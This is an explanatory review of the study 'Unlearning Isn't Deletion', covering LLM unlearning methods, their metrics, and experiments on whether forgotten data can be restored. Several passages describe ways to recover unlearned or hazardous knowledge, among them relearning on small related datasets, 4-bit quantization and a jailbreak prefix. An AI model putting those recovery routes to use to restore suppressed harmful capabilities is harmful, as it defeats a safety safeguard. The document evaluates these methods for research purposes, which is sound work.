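# "Unlearning Isn't Deletion": a study of whether unlearning in language models can be reversed

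## What did the study ask, and how did it test unlearning?

Machine unlearning techniques are meant to make a trained AI model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the techniques now used on large language models remove the unwanted information or only keep it out of the model's output. They found that the techniques often suppress the information and rarely remove it cleanly. Many models that seemed to have forgotten a body of text regained their old performance after brief further training, and most of the models that did not recover had lost their other abilities too.

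The study first appeared as a preprint in May 2025. It covered six unlearning methods and two models, and distinguished reversible from irreversible forgetting. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, the much revised version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, divides each kind of forgetting by whether the rest of the model's performance is preserved. It also adds five models, several newer unlearning methods, a comparison of ways to recover lost performance, and a single number that measures how far unlearning has shifted a model's internal activity.

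### Why unlearn, and why not retrain?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, so that the tokens in the training text become more likely. The model also memorises some passages. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model might therefore give out social security numbers, reproduce copyrighted novels, or help someone troubleshoot making a biological weapon. Model builders also have a legal concern, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation grants a "right to be forgotten", which, according to the survey *SoK* (2025), requires them to delete data on request.

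The surest way to comply would be to retrain the model from scratch on everything except the data in question. Researchers call the data to unlearn the forget set, $D_f$, and the remaining training data the retain set, $D_r$. An ideal unlearning procedure would produce a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained on $D_r$ alone.

The obstacle to retraining is the amount of computation it takes. Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, calculated this for Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights trained on three trillion tokens. Retraining it would take about 1.08×10²³ arithmetic operations. Unlearning 2,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens each takes about 3×10¹⁷ operations with the simplest method, and about twice that with methods that also train on retain data.

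The ideal comparison would be a model retrained without the forget set. Since nobody does that retraining, Yao and colleagues instead tested the original Yi-6B on unseen text of the same kind. On GitHub code, it correctly predicted 80.7% of tokens in files it had trained on and 72.9% in new ones. On arXiv papers, it predicted 69.0% in both cases. Because so much of code and scientific prose is predictable, a model that had never seen the forget set would still predict most of its tokens correctly, so unlearning that lowers accuracy on that set to zero goes too far.

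### What the usual measures record

Forget accuracy is the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly, and retain accuracy is the same measure for the retain set. Xu and colleagues report a forget accuracy of 78.9% and a retain accuracy of 65.5% for the original Yi-6B. Unlearning should lower forget accuracy without lowering retain accuracy.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct token. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Accuracy measures only whether the model's top guess is right, whereas perplexity keeps rising as the probability of the correct token falls. The original Yi-6B has a perplexity of 3.8 on the forget set and 7.8 on the retain set. After some unlearning runs, perplexity is infinite.

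The third measure is a membership test, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Xu and colleagues use min-k%, a test introduced by Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. For a text $x$, the test picks out the set $I_k(x)$ of the k% of positions with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

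$$\text{min-}k\%(x) = \frac{1}{|I_k(x)|}\sum_{i \in I_k(x)} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A higher score suggests that the text was in the model's training data. Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best in their trials. To judge a whole set of texts, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from another. An AUC of 50% means that the scores do not distinguish the two groups. An AUC far below 50% is no better, because the forget texts then stand out as unusually improbable.

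What the AUC measures also depends on which texts are compared with the forget texts. Yao and colleagues used unseen texts. Xu and colleagues describe their AUC as a measure of how well the scores separate forget texts from retain texts, both of which are in the training data by definition. The original model's AUC of about 71% on that comparison therefore presumably reflects differences between the two sets of texts more than membership in the training data. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the AUC as evidence of deletion.

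### How each method changes the model

Most of the methods fine-tune the model, that is, they train it further on a small amount of data. They minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(D_f) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts.

**Gradient ascent (GA)** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Training normally lowers the negative log-probability of the correct text $y$ after a prompt $x$; GA raises it, which amounts to minimising

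$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability. This loss has no floor. Zhang and colleagues show, in a simple classifier, that an example which the model already gets wrong goes on pushing the weights with undiminished force, so that the model drifts away at a steady rate. In their experiments on language models the result was soon gibberish.

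Two variants add a term to preserve the model's behavior on the retain set. GA+GD keeps training the model on the retain text with ordinary gradient descent, using the loss $-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. GA+KL only discourages changes in the model's predictions on that text, by penalizing the gap between the current and original models' predicted probability distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

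**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** comes from work on training models with human preferences, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues kept only the worse half and put the forget set in that role. Write $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the current probability of the forget text divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

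$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating gives the GA gradient multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins exactly as GA does. With $\beta = 1$, once the text's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the multiplier is down to about 0.18. The push fades as the forgetting proceeds, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under GA. Slower does not mean absent: Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, saw models collapse under NPO as well when training went on long enough. Xu and colleagues test NPO alone and with the KL penalty on the retain set (NPO+KL).

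**Random labels** is the simplest of the six original methods. It replaces the correct tokens in the forget set with random ones and trains the model on those. The rationale is that a model that never saw the text would guess at random. Yao and colleagues object that this is often false. If a passage in the forget set also has a duplicate in the retain set, a model retrained without the forget set would still predict it well.

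The ICML version adds four methods that work in other ways:

- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on a middle layer of the model, where it steers the internal activations for forget texts towards a random target.
- UnDIAL subtracts a fixed amount from the model's raw score for each token to forget, turns the adjusted scores into probabilities, and trains the model to match them. Dong and colleagues credit its stability to this fixed target, which GA and NPO lack.
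- AltPO (alternate preference optimization) combines negative feedback on the forget answers with positive feedback on plausible alternatives, so that the model does not lapse into nonsense.
- PDU, a primal-dual method, treats performance on the retain set as an explicit constraint and, within it, flattens the differences between the model's scores for competing tokens on the forget set.

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Xu and colleagues combine with GA+GD, selects which weights to change. It scores each weight by how much a small adjustment to it would alter the forget loss, on the condition that the model still minimises its loss on the retain set. Unlearning then updates only the high-scoring weights. The hope is that changing these weights will cause the most forgetting with the least harm.

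### The experiments

The main experiments use two pairings of model and data. In the first, which Xu and colleagues call the simple task, Yi-6B unlearns arXiv abstracts and GitHub code from a collection that Yao and colleagues assembled. Unusually, Yi's developers supplied samples of the model's pre-training data for this collection, so the model had trained on the forget set. In the complex task, Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, unlearns mathematical problems from the NuminaMath-1.5 dataset. This task has no clearly defined retain set, so only GA, NPO and random labels apply. The scores are accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K.

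The study also ran the simple task on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B, using GA on all five and NPO on two of them. These models probably trained on the texts in the forget set, but no documentation confirms it. When Yao and colleagues asked the developers of open models for training data, only Yi's developers agreed.

Two settings, the learning rate and the number of removal requests (N), control how strongly unlearning affects the model. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. In single unlearning, N is 1 and the learning rate is 3, 4 or 5×10⁻⁶. In continual unlearning, the requests arrive one after another and each starts from the model produced by the previous one, so damage can build up. Xu and colleagues ran series of 6 to 100 requests at learning rates from 3×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁵, and went up to 6×10⁻⁵ on some of the additional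 models. For Yi-6B, they also tracked CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and GSM8K to see whether the model kept its general abilities.

Relearning is a brief fine-tuning after unlearning, meant to restore the model's earlier performance. In the standard comparison, the relearning data is the same size as the forget set and comes from one of three sources: the forget set itself, the retain set, or unrelated text. The full pre-training data is excluded because anyone with enough of it could rebuild the original model. Relearning on the forget set requires having the text the model was supposed to forget, whereas anyone can get unrelated text.

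### Four kinds of forgetting

The definitions compare a performance score $E$, such as forget accuracy, at three moments: for the original model ($\theta_0$), after unlearning ($\theta_u$) and after relearning ($\theta_r$). Forgetting is reversible if

$$E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0)$$

and irreversible if

$$E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0).$$

The study subtracts each later score from the original to get two performance drops, $\Delta_u = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_u)$ after unlearning and $\Delta_r = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_r)$ after relearning. When forgetting is reversible, $\Delta_u$ is clearly above zero and $\Delta_r$ is near zero. When it is irreversible, $\Delta_r$ stays about as large as $\Delta_u$.

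Forgetting is catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses along with performance on the forget set, and non-catastrophic if retain performance stays near its original level. Combining the two distinctions gives four regimes.

| Regime | Retain-set drop after unlearning | Forget-set drop after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Small | Near zero |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Large | Near zero |
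| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Small | Still large |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Large | Still large |

The third row is the aim of unlearning: the model loses the chosen data for good and keeps everything else.

In an invented example, a model starts with forget accuracy of 80% and retain accuracy of 65%. Unlearning lowers them to 12% and 9%, and relearning restores them to 78% and 64%. The forgetting is catastrophic because the scores fall by 68 and 56 points after unlearning, and reversible because they end up within 2 points and 1 point of their original values after relearning. If relearning had raised the scores only to 14% and 10%, the forgetting would count as catastrophic and irreversible. The model's accuracy before relearning would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish them. The study's internal measurements are meant to do that.

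The definitions leave some room for judgement because ≪ and ≈ have no fixed thresholds. Xu and colleagues concede that precise thresholds are hard to set, since they would depend on the unlearning method and the task. A model that regains half of its lost accuracy on the forget set fits neither formula well. The label depends as much on the relearning procedure as on the model. Forgetting that persists after retraining on a small amount of unrelated text may be reversed by retraining on the forget set itself.

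## Can unlearned models be restored, and by what means?

Whether relearning works depends largely on how strongly unlearning changed the model. When Xu and colleagues ran unlearning at learning rates of 3 to 6×10⁻⁶, relearning returned most models to roughly their original accuracy. At 3×10⁻⁵ and above, no model recovered fully, and relearning made some worse.

### One removal request

GA lowered Yi-6B's forget accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4% after a single unlearning request at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. Relearning on the forget set raised it to 76.6%. NPO lowered forget accuracy only to 76.2% and random labels only to 77.7%, so relearning had little to reverse with either method.

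GA reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a sixth on both the forget set and the retain set. At the lowest learning rate, retain accuracy fell 11.5 points, from 65.5% to 54.0%, and relearning on the forget set brought it back to 65.2%. Higher learning rates caused larger losses. Xu and colleagues put the loss of retain accuracy at 2–5% for most methods.

In the preprint, GA+GD unlearning was more selective at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, where it cut forget accuracy by 10.4 points and retain accuracy by only 2. Relearning returned forget accuracy to 77.2%, so this forgetting was just as easy to reverse.

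### A series of requests

Continual unlearning does far more damage. The table shows Yi-6B's forget accuracy (%) after unlearning and after relearning on all the forget sets combined. The original model scored 78.9%.

| Method | 3×10⁻⁶, 100 requests | 5×10⁻⁶, 100 requests | 3×10⁻⁵, 100 requests | 3×10⁻⁵, 6 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 16.8 → 80.8 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 36.3 → 70.5 |
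| GA+GD | 78.8 → 81.8 | 3.6 → 81.2 | 9.7 → 2.2 | 77.0 → 61.6 |
| GA+KL | 35.4 → 81.0 | 9.1 → 81.1 | 9.0 → 1.7 | 53.0 → 66.6 |
| NPO | 78.3 → 81.2 | 50.1 → 82.7 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 71.6 → 71.2 |
| NPO+KL | 78.4 → 83.8 | 77.6 → 83.8 | 64.3 → 60.7 | 74.7 → 67.6 |
| Random labels | 3.8 → 80.5 | 0.1 → 80.8 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 0.4 → 72.7 |

Xu and colleagues report these results twice, and the versions differ by more than a point on four of the unlearned models: GA+KL and random labels at 3×10⁻⁶, and NPO+KL and random labels after six requests. The figures above come from the fuller version in the appendix. The shorter version seems to contain a copying error, since its two entries for six requests repeat the relearned models' scores.

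GA at 5×10⁻⁶ is the clearest case of recovery. Relearning raised retain accuracy from 6.2% to 64.9% along with forget accuracy, and also restored abilities unrelated to the forget set. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, the unlearned model scored 19.6%, no better than guessing, and the relearned model scored 70.2%. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the score rose from 0% to 39.9%, compared with 39.6% before unlearning. The relearning data was code and arXiv abstracts, which are unlikely to have taught the model school maths from scratch.

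With the same method and number of requests but a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, relearning could not restore the model. Its accuracy on the forget set rose only to 2.1%, and it still solved no GSM8K problems.

A high score after relearning does not always mean that the model was restored. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, GA+GD, NPO and NPO+KL left accuracy on the forget set within one percentage point of the original, so there was almost nothing to restore. Their scores of 81% to 84% after relearning mainly reflect extra training on the forget set.

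The runs with six requests are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues give NPO as an example of easy recovery there, but its forget accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%, and its GSM8K score dropped from 24.7% to 2.0%. With GA+GD, relearning on the forget set lowered accuracy on that set by more than 15 points. Training on a text normally improves a model's predictions of it, so the relearning step itself must have done damage. The study's tables list relearning runs under the same learning rate as the unlearning runs before them. If relearning did use that rate, some of the failures at 3×10⁻⁵ may be due to harsh relearning rather than lost information. Relearning the same models at a lower rate would help separate the two explanations.

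### Other models, tasks and methods

The additional models show the same split between reversible and irreversible forgetting. At a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁶, GA cut Llama-3-8B's forget accuracy from 76.4% to 0.4%, and relearning restored it to 76.5%. At 5×10⁻⁵, accuracy fell to zero and relearning did not raise it. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, withstood GA better, keeping a forget accuracy of 48.4% at 5×10⁻⁶, which relearning raised to 77.0%. At 6×10⁻⁵, its accuracy also collapsed, and relearning did not restore it.

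After unlearning with NPO at 6×10⁻⁵, relearning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 30.1% to 45.2% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 20.6% to 43.6%. Both models regained a substantial part of their lost accuracy but remained far below their original level, so the results fit neither definition.

On the mathematical task, Qwen-2.5-7B originally scored 80.1% on GSM8K and 9.0% on MATH, a harder benchmark. Six GA requests at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ reduced both scores to zero, and relearning brought them back to 77.8% and 9.3%. After 100 requests at the same learning rate, both scores stayed at zero even with relearning. Yi-6B had recovered from 100 requests at that rate, so the point at which forgetting becomes irreversible varies with the model and the task.

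The MATH scores are a poor measure of forgetting because NPO raised them. Six unlearning requests at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ increased the score from 9.0% to 24.1%, and relearning then lowered it to 16.5%. The GSM8K scores followed the expected pattern more closely, falling to 71.8% after unlearning and recovering to 75.7% after relearning.

The four newer methods come closer to what unlearning is supposed to do. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, they lowered forget accuracy much more than retain accuracy, but relearning reversed nearly all of the loss. The next table gives their results on the simple task at the lowest and highest learning rates, after unlearning and after relearning.

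| Method | Forget accuracy, 3×10⁻⁶ | Retain accuracy, 3×10⁻⁶ | Forget accuracy, 3×10⁻⁵ | Retain accuracy, 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.9 → 79.8 | 58.6 → 64.6 | 2.3 → 45.5 | 5.1 → 56.8 |
| UnDIAL | 46.5 → 79.5 | 59.4 → 65.1 | 7.9 → 61.3 | 18.4 → 60.2 |
| AltPO | 41.7 → 77.6 | 56.2 → 63.5 | 4.8 → 52.4 | 11.6 → 58.7 |
| PDU | 36.2 → 74.8 | 53.1 → 61.7 | 1.6 → 41.2 | 4.8 → 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, all four methods severely damaged the model at first, and relearning repaired it unevenly. After relearning, the PDU model was about 11 points below the original Yi-6B in retain accuracy and 38 points below it in forget accuracy. PDU's lasting damage was therefore mostly to the forget set, whereas GA ruined accuracy on both sets. PDU's result is partway to targeted removal, though the rest of the model also lost significant accuracy.

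### Why the membership score recovers when the model does not

The membership test is misleading for models that collapsed permanently. GA with 100 requests at 3×10⁻⁵ lowered Yi-6B's AUC from 70.9% to 26.1%. Relearning raised it to 74.5%, above the original, but forget accuracy remained at 2.1%. Similarly, on the mathematical task, a relearned Qwen model had an AUC of 99.2%, almost exactly its original value, but solved no problems on either benchmark.

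Xu and colleagues attribute such rebounds to the test's sensitivity to shallow changes near the model's output. Another, simpler reason is that the AUC depends only on how the forget texts rank against the retain texts, so it can be high even when the model predicts both badly.

The relearned GA model, for example, had a perplexity of about 137,000 on the forget set and 758,000 on the retain set. Both are worse than the 64,000 it would have if it gave every token in Yi-6B's 64,000-token vocabulary the same probability. But relearning on the forget set had made those texts more probable than the retain texts, which is enough to give most of them the higher score. Before relearning, the forget texts were the less probable of the two, because GA had lowered their probability the most.

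With random labels, judging by AUC alone would lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that unlearning had hardly affected the model. After 100 requests at 3×10⁻⁵, the unlearned model predicted no tokens correctly, and its perplexity was close to 64,000 on both sets, as if it were guessing uniformly. Yet its AUC was still 65.1%, only about 6 points below the original model's.

### Recovery without relearning

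Relearning requires access to the weights and some computation. Xu and colleagues also tried four easier ways of recovering the forget set. They tested all four on one Yi-6B model, whose forget accuracy GA had reduced to 0% with 100 requests at a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁶.

| Attempt | Forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.00 |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01 |
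| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03 |
| A fixed jailbreak prefix (text meant to bypass a model's restrictions) | 0.03 |
| Relearning | 78.21 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that only explicit retraining can reverse this kind of collapse. Their conclusion is plausible for prompting, which can only draw on abilities the model still has. A model that cannot predict even the most common tokens can no longer produce ordinary text.

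The result is weak evidence about models that still work. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a technique that recovers supposedly forgotten knowledge from other unlearned models by emphasising the relevant key words in the prompt.

Quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, can also undo unlearning in working models. Developers routinely quantize models before deploying them, so they could recover unlearned data without intending to. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GA and NPO with and without terms that protect the retain set. With these terms, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

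One experiment used BBC news articles and scored models' answers to questions about them. The original model scored 63.9, and unlearning with GA+KL reduced this to 27.1. A model that had never trained on the articles scored 33.1. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 4 bits reversed most of the unlearning, raising its score to 50.9. After the same rounding, the original model scored 54.4 and the model that had never trained on the articles scored 36.0. Rounding the unlearned model to 8 bits had little effect, giving a score of 29.0.

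The explanation lies in the size of the changes that unlearning makes. Simple quantization to $b$ bits replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}}$$

In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, an unlearning shift of 0.25 has a 1% chance of moving a weight across a boundary at 4 bits and a 16% chance at 8 bits. Otherwise the original and unlearned weights round to the same value, and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) gives much the same explanation. Methods that protect the retain set are especially vulnerable to this because they keep the weights close to their original values.

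Zhang, Wang and colleagues found, as Xu and colleagues did, that 4-bit rounding did not restore a model that GA alone had destroyed. But on the news articles, where NPO alone had reduced the scores for both forget and retain questions to zero, 4-bit rounding raised them to 25.4 and 27.9. A collapsed model can thus regain some knowledge without retraining, so the conclusion Xu and colleagues draw from their single GA model is too general.

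Later experiments found smaller effects. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. GA lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 26.0%, about chance for four options, and 4-bit quantization then raised it to 31.0%. With NPO, quantization lowered accuracy slightly, from 44.3% to 42.3%. The largest increase after quantization in their main results was about 13 points, for an NPO variant on cybersecurity questions.

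Sadhu and colleagues calculate that typical weight changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the rounding step, and argue that quantization erases them. But if it erased them all, the GA model should have returned to nearly 76%. It did not, probably because some weights cross a rounding boundary and each moves by a whole step. Across billions of weights, these jumps could preserve much of the original change.

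Some unlearning methods hold up well under quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues themselves largely prevented the rebound by using a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, though this somewhat weakened its other abilities. *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose forgetting mostly survives both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for forgotten knowledge by 9.4 points on news articles and lowered it by 5.4 on books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduced recovery by perturbing only about 0.1% of the model's weights. Quantization is a weaker test than relearning, though, because relearning can change the weights in whatever way best restores performance.

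### How much the relearning data matters

Since an attacker may not have the forgotten text, Xu and colleagues tested relearning on the collapsed GA model with different amounts of data from each of the three sources. The first column gives the amount of data as a percentage of the forget set's size, and the other columns give forget accuracy.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
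|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

A tenth of the forget set produced more recovery than a full-sized set of unrelated text. In the later experiment, all three data sources produced a large recovery when the sets were full-sized, but only the forget set worked when they were small. The preprint's claim that the choice of data made little difference, which was based on measurements inside the model, was therefore too simple.

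Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that someone without the forgotten text may still need very little data to reverse unlearning if the data is on a related topic. They did so with small, loosely related datasets. In one case, relearning on public medical articles led a model to give harmful information again. Xu and colleagues instead used unrelated text, and tried to restore a model that could no longer predict any of the forget set's tokens. Their results for unrelated text therefore don't set a lower limit on the data an attacker would need.

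### The WAGLE exception

Xu and colleagues combined GA+GD with WAGLE, which restricts the updates to selected weights. Forget accuracy fell to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. They describe this result as "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that spares the rest of the model, which is the goal of unlearning.

Two other models behaved similarly after 50 requests. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 78.3% to 48.5%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it to 53.2%. Llama-3-8B fell from 76.4% to 42.6%, and the same kind of relearning raised it to 49.8%.

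Retain accuracy fell by 9.6 points in the main case, 6.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 10 for Llama-3-8B. This damage to the rest of the model is not negligible, and without a fixed threshold, it is debatable whether it is small enough to count as sparing the model.

A more serious problem is that Xu and colleagues report no attempt to relearn the WAGLE models on the forget set, which was by far the most effective relearning data for the GA models. After unlearning, the UnDIAL model at 3×10⁻⁶ had a forget accuracy of 46.5% and a retain accuracy of 59.4%, much like the WAGLE version of Qwen3-8B-Base at 48.5% and 56.5%. Yet relearning raised the UnDIAL model's forget accuracy to 79.5%, slightly above its level before unlearning. The WAGLE models' resistance may therefore owe as much to the choice of relearning data as to the unlearning method.

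## Can measurements inside the model tell removal from suppression?

Xu and colleagues measured how far unlearning had changed a model's internal activity. For some models, the size of the change indicates whether relearning will work. But it doesn't show whether a particular piece of information is still in the model. More direct tests compare the unlearned model with one that never had the information, or transplant activity from one model into another.

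### Measuring how far a model has moved

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Xu and colleagues ran the same texts through the original, unlearned and relearned models and compared the activations layer by layer.

Three of their measurements use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, and the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first.

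**PCA similarity** is the cosine of the angle between a layer's first principal component in the original model and in the updated (unlearned or relearned) model:

$$\text{similarity}_i = \frac{c_{i,1}^{\text{orig}} \cdot c_{i,1}^{\text{upd}}}{\lVert c_{i,1}^{\text{orig}}\rVert \, \lVert c_{i,1}^{\text{upd}}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the main direction is unchanged, and 0 means it has turned by a right angle. Xu and colleagues interpret −1 as a reversal, but a principal component has no inherent sign, so −1 can also mean the direction is unchanged.

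**PCA shift** measures how far the layer's average activation, $\bar h_i$, has moved along the original model's first two components:

$$s_i = \left( (\bar h_i^{\text{upd}} - \bar h_i^{\text{orig}}) \cdot c_{i,1}^{\text{orig}},\; (\bar h_i^{\text{upd}} - \bar h_i^{\text{orig}}) \cdot c_{i,2}^{\text{orig}} \right)$$

**Mean PCA distance** is the average length of these shifts over all $L$ layers:

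$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert s_i \rVert$$

Suppose a model has two layers, with shifts of (3, 4) and (0, 1). The shifts have lengths √(9 + 16) = 5 and 1, so the mean PCA distance is (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how two models arrange the same set of texts relative to one another. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two models, with one row per input. Multiplying $X$ by its transpose gives a table of how similar each input's activations are to every other's. The matrix $H$ subtracts the averages, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

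$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{Tr}(\tilde K_X \tilde K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(\tilde K_X^2)}\,\sqrt{\text{Tr}(\tilde K_Y^2)}}, \qquad \tilde K_X = HXX^{\top}H$$

CKA is 1 if the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if they have little in common. Because of the subtraction, CKA doesn't change when every activation moves by the same amount. Mean PCA distance measures only how far the average moves, so the two measurements complement each other.

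**Fisher information** concerns the weights. For each weight $w_j$, its diagonal entry is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight:

$$F_{jj} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x; w)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2\right]$$

A high value means a small change to the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues plot each layer's values as a histogram. A shift to the left means the predictions have become less sensitive to the weights.

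### What the measurements showed

A single GA request hardly changed Yi-6B internally. PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 across the layers. Similarity dipped slightly in the early and final layers, but relearning removed these dips. The Fisher histograms shifted a little and then shifted back.

A hundred requests changed the model much more, and how much depended on the learning rate. The table gives the mean PCA distance from the original Yi-6B, before and after relearning.

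| Learning rate | Distance on the forget set | Distance on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 9.6 → 2.1 | 6.9 → 1.6 |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 11.5 → 1.4 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 133.2 → 104.6 | 121.5 → 95.3 |

These figures are averages over four runs with different random seeds and request orders. The runs varied widely. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, the 95% confidence interval for the forget-set distance before relearning is 60 to 206, which is still well above the interval of 2 to 21 at 5×10⁻⁶. At every learning rate, the model moved almost as far on the retain set as on the forget set, so the change was not specific to the unwanted data.

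The other measurements showed the same split. At the two lower learning rates, relearning largely restored them. At 3×10⁻⁵, GA brought CKA close to zero in most layers, and relearning did not restore it. The Fisher histograms shifted left by several orders of magnitude in the middle and later layers and stayed there. NPO caused smaller changes than GA.

### Does the distance predict recovery?

Xu and colleagues claim that the distance before relearning predicts whether relearning will succeed, even when accuracy has fallen to zero. GA reduced two Yi-6B models to zero accuracy. The one trained at a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁶ had a distance of 31.7 and recovered, while the one trained at 3×10⁻⁵ had a distance of 133 and did not.

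Anyone who knew the learning rates could have made the same prediction without looking inside the model. The distance might help an outside auditor who didn't know them, though the auditor would need a copy of the original model.

The study's other results show that no single threshold works for all models and methods.

| Model | Unlearning | Distance before relearning | Forget accuracy (%), before → after relearning |
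|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | GA, 6×10⁻⁶ | 31.7 | 0.0 → 78.2 |
| Yi-6B | AltPO, 3×10⁻⁵ | 31.8 | 4.8 → 52.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | GA, 5×10⁻⁶ | 40.4 | 48.4 → 77.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GA, 6×10⁻⁵ | 33.9 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GA, 5×10⁻⁶ | 2.6 | 0.0 → 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPO, 6×10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 20.6 → 43.6 |

Qwen3-14B recovered from a distance of 40.4 and Yi-6B from 31.7, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from 33.9. One likely reason for this inconsistency is that the distance is in raw activation units, whose scale differs between models. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing internal displacement by the size of the original activations.

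Rescaling would not help with comparisons between methods on the same model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO moved the activations half as far as GA at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, yet the NPO model recovered much less. In Yi-6B, GA and AltPO moved the activations almost equally far, but the models recovered by very different amounts. The AltPO run used a learning rate five times as high, so harsher relearning may account for part of the gap.

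The training data matters as well. Xu and colleagues also tried GA on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. At 3×10⁻⁵, Yi-6B's distance was only 12.0, but relearning reduced it only slightly, to 11.0, whereas on the code and abstracts it had reduced a similar distance of 11.5 to 1.4.

The distance predicts forget accuracy after relearning better when the four newer methods are compared with one another on Yi-6B. At 3×10⁻⁵, UnDIAL, AltPO, RMU and PDU had distances of 24.7, 31.8, 40.3 and 45.7, and the further a model had moved, the lower its forget accuracy was after relearning. But forget accuracy before relearning predicts the same order. Over all twelve runs of these methods, ranking the models by distance and by accuracy before relearning gives the same order except for one swapped pair, so measuring the distance added almost nothing for these models.

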